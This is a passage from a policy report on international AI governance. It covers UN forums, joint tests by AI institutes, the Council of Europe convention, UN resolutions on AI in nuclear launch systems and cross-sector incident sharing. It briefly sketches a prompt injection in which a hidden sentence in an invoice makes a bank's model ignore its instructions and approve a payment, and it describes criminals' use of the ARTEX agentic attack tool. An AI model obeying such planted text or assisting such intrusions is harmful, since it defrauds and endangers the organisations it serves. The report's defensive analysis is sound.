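The leaders also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN system, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea simply because of its link to the UN. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the matter because they are smaller and more focused.

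The comparison with the IAEA has limits. Its inspectors can count spent fuel assemblies, but a trained AI model is a set of files that someone can copy in minutes. AI inspectors would probably have to start with something more visible, such as the data centres where companies train the largest models. A permanent body can also be slow, as the IAEA's work on AI guidance shows.

The call is a set of shared principles that does not legally bind the 20 countries behind it. It could still help in the UN consultations before May 2027, because those countries can propose wording they already agree on.

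### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. Nine countries and the EU linked theirs in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names.

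The members have run three joint exercises, mainly to find out how to test models in a comparable way:

1. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one version of Meta's Llama model for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
2. In the second exercise, which Singapore led, the testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.
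3. In 2025, Singapore and the UK led tests of AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

In the second exercise, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so a supplier's English test results may not apply at a plant whose staff work in another language. The AI models that marked the answers also sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so a regulator should ask whether people or AI models marked the supplier's tests.

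The third exercise was mostly about testing methods, so it did not rank models. The choice of method can change the reported result. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a test network on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while a laboratory that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares them might conclude that the second laboratory tested a far more dangerous agent.

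A common testing method would let a small country rely on another country's tests, much as countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The network hasn't reached that stage. Its exercises don't produce certificates, and developers don't have to pass them to sell a model. The tests also don't cover plausible but wrong advice to equipment operators, the error that nuclear and transport regulators worry about most.

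### The G7 code and the OECD questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 group of large advanced economies endorsed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including assessing risks before and after release, reporting a model's limitations and protecting it against theft. Under the code, developers assessing risks should consider whether a model could control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. An infrastructure operator could therefore ask its AI supplier to share that part of its assessment.

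In February 2025, the OECD launched a system for companies to report on how they apply the code. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire on topics including risk evaluation, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

Buyers can compare suppliers because all participating companies answer the same questions. But the companies describe their own work, and nobody audits the answers. A developer can write that it tests extensively for cyber risks without saying how many tests the model failed. Companies can also choose not to take part. For a licensee, the questionnaire is probably most useful as a starting point for further questions.

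G7 leaders discussed AI again in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Their commitments focused on protecting children, for instance by making chatbots age-appropriate. They also discussed how to share information about incidents. A power company or bank would find this more useful, but the talks alone do not provide a working system.

### The Council of Europe convention

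The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, after talks that also involved the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Companies, academics and civil society groups contributed as observers. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first international legally binding treaty of its kind, though it will not be binding until it enters into force.

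The convention mainly requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles include transparency, accountability, equal treatment, privacy and reliability. The transparency rules include telling users when AI has generated content, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties must also have procedures to find, assess and reduce risks, and must repeat and document this work. Where appropriate, this includes testing a system before its first use. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

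If a public hospital used a language model to decide which patients see a surgeon first, the state would have to assess in advance whether the model disadvantages some of them, for example because it handles their language badly. If the decision significantly affects a patient's rights, that patient should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to challenge the decision.

The convention's duties are strictest for public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose, but can choose how. Under declarations listed in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU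 will apply them mainly through its AI Act. European companies must already follow that law, so the EU's ratification probably changes little for them.

There are also three exemptions:

- A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law.
- Research and development is exempt until the system is available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
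- National defence is outside the convention altogether.

The exemptions could matter a great deal at a nuclear plant. If a private licensee uses AI to predict pump failures, the convention applies only through the state's looser duty for companies. If the plant uses AI to look for saboteurs among its visitors, the state may exempt that use on national security grounds. The convention doesn't mention nuclear energy or critical infrastructure, but a lawyer could still argue that a state has to manage the risk because an accident threatens the right to life. The EU's AI Act is more specific, because it treats AI safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water as high-risk.

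The convention has 21 signatories. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. France and Germany don't appear separately, because the EU signed. China has not signed. On 15 May 2026 the EU became the first to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Overheid.nl still listed no other ratification on 23 October.

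The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once three months have passed after the fifth ratification, the convention takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the other four had all ratified on 24 October 2026, the earliest date would have been 1 February 2027, so the convention is not in force in December 2026.

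Once the convention is in force, the parties will report on what they have done and discuss it at a conference. The convention provides for no international inspectors or fines. Each party has to supervise its own authorities and companies, so a lot will depend on whether its regulators have the staff and legal powers to do so.

### A common basis or a substitute for rules

Sector regulators have little formal role in these forums. Diplomats and ministers usually speak for governments, scientists sit on the Panel as individuals, and the test network consists of AI institutes and similar offices. The table sorts the main results by the six steps and shows how each deals with nuclear energy and other critical infrastructure.

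| Forum or text | Furthest step by December 2026 | Nuclear energy and other critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Mandate; the next Dialogue may produce shared principles | The General Assembly named neither in the mandate; the Panel discusses attacks on critical infrastructure |
| AI summits | Shared principles | The Bletchley signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology |
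| Finnish and Norwegian call | Shared principles of 20 countries | Stubb cites the IAEA as a model for a new body |
| Network of AI institutes | Published test methods, but no agreed standard | Cyberattacks on computer systems, without a nuclear case |
| G7 code and OECD questionnaire | Voluntary guidance, with self-reporting | The code mentions interference with critical infrastructure |
| Council of Europe convention | Adopted treaty, not in force | Neither |

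Supporters of these forums can argue that binding rules in other sectors also began with slow preparation. Governments spent three years reviewing treaties before they started the code for autonomous ships. In medicine, three regulators published principles that a much larger forum later adopted almost unchanged. Common test methods and a shared account of an incident could prepare for binding rules on AI in the same way. Countries that can't afford their own experts benefit most, because they get the Panel's findings and don't have to rely on a company's description of its product.

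A universal forum also gives its decisions a legitimacy that a small group lacks. But *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) points out that including everyone makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum everyone will accept. The Geneva summary seems to support this. Every delegation can back children's rights and better access to computers, but agreeing on who may stop the release of a dangerous model is much harder.

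Critics fear that these meetings let governments and companies look active without accepting obligations. The UN Panel provides some evidence for this. It found more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, concentrated among companies and rarely accompanied by any measure of their real effects, and warned that governance risks becoming symbolic. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called in Geneva for existing commitments to be carried out, with funding and measurable progress.

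It is harder to show that the talk has prevented binding rules. The United States declined to sign even the voluntary Paris statement, so it probably would not have accepted a strict treaty if there had been no summits. The EU took part in the summits while writing its AI Act. But a promise can delay a rule less visibly, when a government waits to see whether companies keep their word. The Seoul commitments made this easy because they gave no outside judge the power to declare that a company had broken them.

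The critics have a stronger case against the summits than against the technical work. After four summits in little more than two years, governments still had no common threshold for severe risk, although ministers had planned to work on one. The institutes' tests were modest, but they already give regulators reasons to ask a supplier which languages it tested, how many attempts it allowed and who marked the answers.

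## United Nations resolutions on AI in nuclear weapons systems

The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue can deal only with civilian AI, so governments discuss AI in weapons through the UN's disarmament bodies. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The resolution passed with 118 votes, but six of the nine nuclear-armed countries that would have to carry it out voted against it.

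### How AI could affect a launch decision

Command, control and communications systems connect a country's leaders to its nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars detect missiles, officers judge whether a signal is an attack, commanders advise the leader, and secure links carry an order to the launch crews. A country can use AI at any of these points without letting it launch a weapon. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) cites a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian thinking in which all three countries stress AI that supports decisions, such as by improving early warning.

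AI could give a leader more or less time to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack. A missile from another continent takes roughly half an hour to arrive. If officers need ten minutes to interpret the sensor data and an AI system needs one, the leader gains nine minutes. But the armed forces may use those minutes to plan a faster response. An opponent that expects this has a reason to speed up its own response, and both leaders could end up with less time than before.

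AI could also mislead people even if it works better than the old system. Suppose a real attack happens once in 1,000 years and a warning system raises one false alarm a year. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, about 100 of every 101 alarms are still false. Officers who have rarely seen a false alarm may be more likely to believe the next one. Attackers are another risk. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) cites experts who warn that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty launch.

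### What the Assembly asked for

The resolution has four operative paragraphs, set out in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025):

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI, until countries have eliminated all nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this and rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. States should also inform relevant forums about these policies, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".
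3. It stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament forums and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on its own agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026.

The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are non-binding recommendations, even when they use "demands", which is about the strongest verb available to it. This one has no deadline and no means of checking compliance, and its only certain consequence was another debate a year later. Mexico, which led the work on the text, told the committee that it would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

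The Assembly did not define AI, but its preamble lists hallucinations among the dangers. People mostly use that term for answers that language models make up. Its inclusion suggests the drafters were thinking of general-purpose AI as well as software that sorts radar signals.

### Who voted for it

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft resolution, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It went first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and where every member can vote. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) reports a committee vote of 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The final Assembly vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

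The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine opponents. Three of them, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, have no nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states divided as follows:

| State | Position on resolution 80/23 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | Too little about the benefits of AI |
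| Russia | Against | Premature, and a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None listed by Reaching Critical Will |
| India | Abstained in the committee | Concepts still unclear; a whole technology should not be stigmatised |
| China, Pakistan | Not among the nine opponents | Both explained their votes in the committee |

The UN's account doesn't name the states that voted in favour or abstained, so the exact positions of China and Pakistan are unclear. At most two of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the draft in the committee.

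The 118 votes in favour represent 61% of the Assembly's 193 members and 93% of the 127 votes cast, which under UN rules exclude abstentions.

Both figures give Kiribati the same weight as the United States, which is reasonable for measuring what governments think but not for measuring practical effect. If another 40 countries without nuclear weapons had voted in favour, support would have risen to 82% of members, but no launch system would have changed. A vote in favour from Russia or the United States would have mattered far more, although it would have raised support by only half a percentage point.

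### The objections and Mexico's reply

France explained its vote jointly with Britain and the United States. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) objects that the text does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The objection has some merit, because the preamble mentions benefits for disarmament, such as better verification, but not fewer false alarms.

This was probably not the whole reason. Australia, an American ally, also wanted the text to say more about the opportunities but still voted in favour. Switzerland voted in favour too, although it wanted the text to explain better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan had similar concerns about balance and abstained. ORF concludes that the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid commitments that could later constrain their strategy. The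 resolution's second paragraph seems the most likely obstacle, because a government that publishes how it keeps people in control also reveals something about how much it has automated.

Mexico could not answer these explanations with one of its own, because the committee's rules bar sponsors from explaining their votes on their own drafts, but it had already made its case in the committee's debates. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* quotes Mexico's warning against "a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Mexico argued that talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation when governments should be preventing conflict. This is a fair reply to calls for faster targeting but a weaker one to the case for better early warning, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war by accident.

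Russia's delegate made a broader objection, telling the committee that separating AI from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such talks. He also said that governments had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. India also said the concepts were unclear, and even Switzerland said the text did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

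Russia is right that definitions are missing, but that doesn't mean governments must wait for them before making any commitments. China and the United States issued a joint statement without them a year earlier.

Mexico had consulted other delegations since July 2025 and changed the draft in response. Switzerland praised the changes for making the text more focused and balanced. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition while the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". The concessions may have won votes from countries without nuclear weapons, but they did not win over any of the six nuclear-armed opponents.

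### What nuclear-armed states have promised themselves

Several opponents of the resolution already say that they keep people in control. On 16 November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a longer statement of this principle, which the Assembly also noted in the resolution's preamble. In October 2025 the United States joined them in repeating it, in a joint statement explaining why all three had voted against the draft.

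| Text | What people must control | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| US–Chinese statement, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | China, United States |
| French and British formula, repeated with the United States in 2025 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions | France, United Kingdom, United States |
| Resolution 80/23 | Command, control and communications systems, including those with AI | The 118 states that voted in favour |

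The texts differ in how they treat the steps before a launch decision. For example, an AI system might sort thousands of sensor readings and report that twelve missiles are approaching. An officer passes on the report without looking at the readings, and the president orders a launch. This arguably complies with the US–Chinese statement, because the president made the decision. Under the French and British formula, a person should also have been involved in the sorting, because the report was critical to informing the president. The resolution's wording would also cover the sorting, since the software is part of the system.

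On this reading, the French, British and American commitment is close to the Assembly's first demand, and more precise about the stage where AI is most likely to mislead people. The three governments were therefore probably objecting more to other parts of the resolution, or to the Assembly making the demand, than to human control itself.

All these texts leave a lot unspecified. An officer with five seconds to press "confirm" is involved in some sense but has little control. Countries also can't check each other's promises, because IAEA inspectors verify nuclear material, not launch software, and no government is likely to show a rival how its warning system works.

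India's position has stayed close to the US–Chinese wording. In 2025 its delegate said that humans would take decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 19 October 2026 India told the First Committee that it espouses "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The 2026 wording is easier to read as a standard for every country.

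A future sponsor could put the French and British formula into an operative paragraph. Those two governments and the United States would then have to vote for their own wording or find another objection. Supporters such as Egypt might see this as a further retreat, but wording that three nuclear-armed states already accept seems more useful than stronger wording that they reject. Persuading China to accept the longer formula would also matter more than gaining a few dozen more votes in the Assembly.

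### The wider resolutions on military AI

The Assembly has dealt separately with military AI as a whole. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, it encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks. It also asked the Secretary-General for a report on governments' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which already had their own expert group. The draft passed in committee by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

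The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58 in December 2025, on the same day as the nuclear resolution, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Supporters made up 87% of members and 97% of votes cast. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. France and Britain did not oppose it, although both had voted against the nuclear resolution. India voted in favour but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict (India (2025)).

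The United States had supported the 2024 resolution. It explained its change of sides in its *Explanation of vote*, saying it will reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Redrafting the text could not meet this objection, as it could a complaint about missing benefits, because the objection is to the UN's involvement. The resolution hardly amounted to control, since its main practical result was a meeting.

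That meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). It was the first UN gathering of its kind, and both states and non-governmental organisations attended. It was formally called an "informal exchange", and the UN's disarmament office was to summarise it for the Assembly. The two wider resolutions have thus reached the second step, a mandate, but only for a report and a discussion.

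Russia also disputes where governments should hold these talks. In its submission to the Secretary-General, it called the expert group on autonomous weapons the "optimal forum". That group works under a treaty on conventional weapons, so it is an awkward place to discuss nuclear launch systems.

Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea, which proposed resolution 80/58, have also led conferences on responsible military AI, starting in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul conference in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it but affirmed much the same principle with the United States two months later, which suggests that its refusal may have had more to do with the rest of the document, or with the hosts, than with the sentence on human control. Russia objects to the underlying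 idea. In a statement to the OSCE, a European security organisation, it opposed making "responsible use" the only approach to regulating military AI.

### The treaty meetings of 2026

The Assembly had suggested using treaty meetings to develop common understandings on AI. The most obvious was the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and five nuclear-armed states have promised to pursue disarmament. The review ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so any sentence on AI in its drafts is only a proposal. Even an agreed text would not have bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty.

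The 2025 resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 only, so keeping it there in 2027 requires a new decision. Members voted separately on the paragraph that set this agenda item and approved it by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions, which was less support than the resolution as a whole received.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, jointly called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, citing the risks of AI (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026). None of the 75 has nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

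## Coordination between sectors and its limits

Diplomats working on military AI, nuclear regulators and bank supervisors mostly work in separate forums. Because these fields share AI suppliers, one fault can affect a nuclear plant, a hospital and a bank in the same week, and each regulator would see only the damage in its own sector. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that failures of AI components could cascade through energy, transport, finance and communications.

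### One flaw in three sectors

Suppose a developer updates a language model, and the new version drops the decimal comma that much of Europe uses in one document out of 2,000, so that "2,5" becomes "25". A hospital, a bank and a nuclear plant all use the model, each through a different vendor's software.

| Day | What happens | Who knows | When the sector's regulator finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
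| 0 | The developer releases the update | Nobody has noticed the fault | Not yet |
| 5 | A hospital pharmacist stops a prescription for 15 mg that should have been 1,5 mg | The hospital and its vendor | If the software counts as a medical device and someone reports the near miss |
| 12 | A customer complains that the bank paid €81250 on an invoice for €812,50 | The bank and its vendor | If the loss is large enough to report |
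| 30 | The developer connects the two vendors' complaints and corrects the model | The developer and those two vendors | If a law or contract makes the developer tell someone |
| 200 | An engineer finds a work instruction that tolerates a leak of 25 litres an hour instead of 2,5 | The plant | If the error affected safety equipment, or if an inspector happens to read the file |

The hospital handles 400 documents a day, so the fault appears there about once every five days. The plant processes 20 a day and would see the fault once every 100 days on average. By the time the developer corrects the model, the plant has written 600 instructions. There is a 26% chance that at least one of them contains the error, and correcting the model does not fix instructions already on file.

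Heavy users of a model can therefore detect faults for users who use it less often but have more to lose. If the pharmacist's discovery had been passed on to the plant on the fifth day, staff there would have had only about 100 instructions to recheck.

A nuclear plant that uses one AI product to check another may still miss an error, such as a misread number, if both products run on the same model. Nuclear engineers guard against such common-cause failures by using different types of equipment for the same job. A plant can do this with AI only if it knows which model each product uses.

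An attack method can spread in the same way. Suppose a criminal hides a sentence in an invoice that makes the model at the bank ignore its instructions and approve the payment. The criminal can then put a similar sentence in a supplier's manual and send it to the plant. The plant needs a warning here too, but whoever writes it has to be more careful, because a full description would teach other criminals the method.

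### The attacks of 2026

The warnings of 2026 mostly concern AI that attackers use, rather than faults in the AI their victims use. The best-known tool is ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026 that coordinates AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, its creator said the tool was only for authorised security tests. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models.

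In a notice of 13 November, the FBI said attackers had targeted finance, energy, healthcare, government, telecommunications and several other sectors since at least August. Some attackers took under three hours to gain privileged access, which gives them wide control of a system. ARTEX is particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals. It also maps which organisations trust each other, so attackers can enter through a weak vendor and move on to its customers. If that vendor serves both a hospital and a power company, they share a risk that neither's regulator is likely to notice.

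The extent of the damage is less certain. The FBI also described an attack on customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack gave access to more than 2,250 accounts, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* explains that the figure refers to accounts where attackers tried to sign in. The FBI did not name any hospital or government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX.

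On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools across government and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA added that attackers still use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. This makes coordination easier, because a hospital and a power company need similar basic defences. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

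In another campaign, which comes closer to common-cause failure, attackers used AI to help write malware for Siemens S7 industrial controllers, which energy, water and agricultural companies use to run pumps and other equipment (TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*). Because these industries use the same controllers, what a water company discovers can matter to a power company. The case does not show that a flaw in a shared language model has caused trouble in several industries, since the shared component was a conventional controller.

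The speed of these attacks limits what any forum can do. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. An international body can help only before an attack, by getting organisations to close weak points, or afterwards, by warning the next target. The FBI published its notice on ARTEX at least ten weeks after the first attacks it mentioned.

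Three national agencies, CISA and its Swiss and Irish counterparts, also issued largely overlapping advice on such tools. The Swiss agency added regular penetration tests, in which a company hires people to attack its own network. The Irish agency added several measures, including limits on creating accounts, bot detection and decoys that expose an intruder. The repetition does little harm, but a company operating in all three countries has to compare three lists to find the differences.

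### Channels that already exist

The broadest channel for coordination is the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. It was set up in October 2020 and has more than 50 UN bodies as members. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO provide its secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. That source does not list the members, so it does not show whether the IAEA is one of them.

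The group's most visible output is information about the UN's own AI projects. ITU counted 729 in its 2025 report, up from 406 in 2024, and the group contributes to a searchable website that now lists more than 800. IAEA staff could use the website to check whether WHO already has a tool for summarising documents. But they wouldn't learn from a list of projects that a model is faulty, and the group's members are UN bodies rather than regulators, licensees or AI developers.

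The IEC's report on nuclear AI uses AI vocabulary from ISO and IEC standards committees. The two organisations also work with ITU on an exchange and a database of AI standards, according to ITU. A nuclear committee can search the database before it drafts its own text, but it would still have to judge whether a general standard is strict enough for a reactor.

The IAEA and the NEA have organised a joint workshop on AI safety. The NEA's regulatory laboratory also cooperates with the IAEA's network for innovation at operating plants, so lessons from the laboratory's mock cases can reach countries outside the project, such as India. This coordination is useful, but both organisations work in the nuclear sector, so the pharmacist's discovery would be unlikely to come up at their meetings.

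### The joint guidance of December 2025

National cyber agencies have produced the most useful cross-sector text so far. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the valves in a dam or the pumps in a waterworks. The guidance covers equipment rather than a single industry, so power and water companies can use the same advice.

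The guidance covers language models and AI agents as well as single-task systems. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models are not reliable enough and can invent plausible answers. This advice is much clearer than the IAEA's 2025 report, which gives conflicting advice on AI in safety-critical systems.

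The agencies also say that small predictive models may run close to the equipment, while companies typically use language models in their office networks, perhaps on data exported from the plant. They prefer designs in which the plant's network sends data out and the AI has no persistent connection back in. An AI system could then read yesterday's pump temperatures and suggest earlier maintenance, but an attacker who took it over could not use that link to reach the pump.

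Two of the recommendations are relevant to the decimal comma problem. The agencies want operators to require a list of the software components in each product, along with details of the AI models and where they are hosted. The plant would then have known which model it depended on. They also want AI vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. But the plant's vendor had received no complaint, so it had nothing to disclose. The developer would have had to warn all its vendors, not just the two that complained.

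The guidance is a finished text at the fourth step, but it is voluntary. Operators have to negotiate disclosure in their contracts, which may be easier for a large power company than for a small waterworks. The agencies note that international AI standards mostly suit office computer systems, so an operator can't simply cite one of those instead.

### Separate incident reports

Several schemes collect incident reports, but for different purposes. The FBI asks victims of ARTEX to contact a field office or its online complaint centre. CISA promotes voluntary sharing of information on AI-related cyber incidents. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre accepts reports online but warns that filing one does not fulfil separate legal or regulatory duties, according to IBTimes UK. A British bank may therefore have to report the same attack to both the centre and its own supervisor.

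The IAEA and the NEA jointly run a system through which countries share lessons from operating events at nuclear power plants. A nuclear regulator may learn through it of a misleading AI answer at a foreign plant. Under the new UN vehicle rules, manufacturers will report serious occurrences to the authorities. Each scheme may work well for its own sector, but hospitals and banks do not report to either.

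The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor covers all sectors. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh use its data to show that recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater press interest. For the same reason, an error that a pharmacist catches in time will probably never appear in it. The G7 has so far only discussed sharing information about incidents.

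These schemes don't cover the decimal comma error. It isn't an attack, so it doesn't belong in a cyber agency's system, and it caused no accident that would make the news. A useful report could still be very short, giving the model and version, the task, the error, its approximate frequency and the date. It would need no patient records or plant drawings.

### What gets in the way

Forums' mandates often separate civilian from military AI, but attackers can use the same tools against both civilian and military targets. US officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX in a series of intrusions, according to a New York Times report cited by Hindustan Times. The targets included an unclassified CIA system and systems at the Department of Agriculture. US agencies have not publicly confirmed Chinese involvement, and China rejects the allegation. The UN's Scientific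 Panel and Global Dialogue, which are limited to civilian AI, could clearly discuss the Department of Agriculture breach, but a government might object if they examined the CIA breach. Cyber agencies have more freedom to work across the two areas. The US National Security Agency, for example, is part of the defence department but helped write the December 2025 guidance for civilian infrastructure.

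Confidentiality causes trouble even within one country. MeriTalk points out that CISA's November alert did not give the number of incidents the agency had handled or identify the federal agencies affected. This is reasonable, since a victim may still have the same weakness. But a foreign energy regulator reading the alert can't tell whether attackers reached any company like those it supervises.

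The history of nuclear safety suggests which information countries can share most easily. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, includes a study of American efforts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The study found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. General advice, such as keeping controllers off the internet, is easier to share because it reveals nothing sensitive, but everyone often has it already. An account of how an AI assistant misled operators in a particular control room is harder to share because it may reveal the room's layout, procedures and weak points.

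Sectors also accept different levels of risk. WHO's guidance covers models that answer patients' written questions, while the nine cyber agencies would keep language models away from safety decisions in industrial plants. Both positions can be reasonable. If a model drafts one wrong answer in 1,000 and a doctor checks each draft, a hospital may be better off than if an overworked doctor wrote every reply. The same error rate would be far too high for a system that had to shut down a reactor. A hospital might therefore tell nobody about a fault it considers minor, even though a nuclear plant would want to know immediately. Sectors would do better to share the facts of a fault and let each regulator decide how serious it is.

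Countries' resources are very unequal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research showing that cloud companies have public data centre regions in only 39 countries and offer specialised AI chips in only 30 of them. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. A regulator elsewhere may have to rent foreign computers to test a model, or rely on someone else's tests. The seven countries behind the December 2025 guidance are all rich, but resources are uneven within rich countries too. TechRadar reported that in July 2026 attackers hit the control systems of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Such utilities are unlikely to employ AI specialists.

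The companies that develop general-purpose models are often missing from sector discussions. The named contributors to the December 2025 guidance are the oil company BP and five network and security companies: Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks. None of them supplies a leading general-purpose model, although the agencies ask vendors for disclosures that only a model's developer could fully provide. Developers do attend more prominent meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic have briefed the UN Security Council, according to a headline listed by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. A developer that sells to every industry has little reason to send an engineer to a meeting of regulators from one sector, such as dams, but would find it harder to decline a joint invitation from the energy, health and banking regulators.

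### The American change of vocabulary

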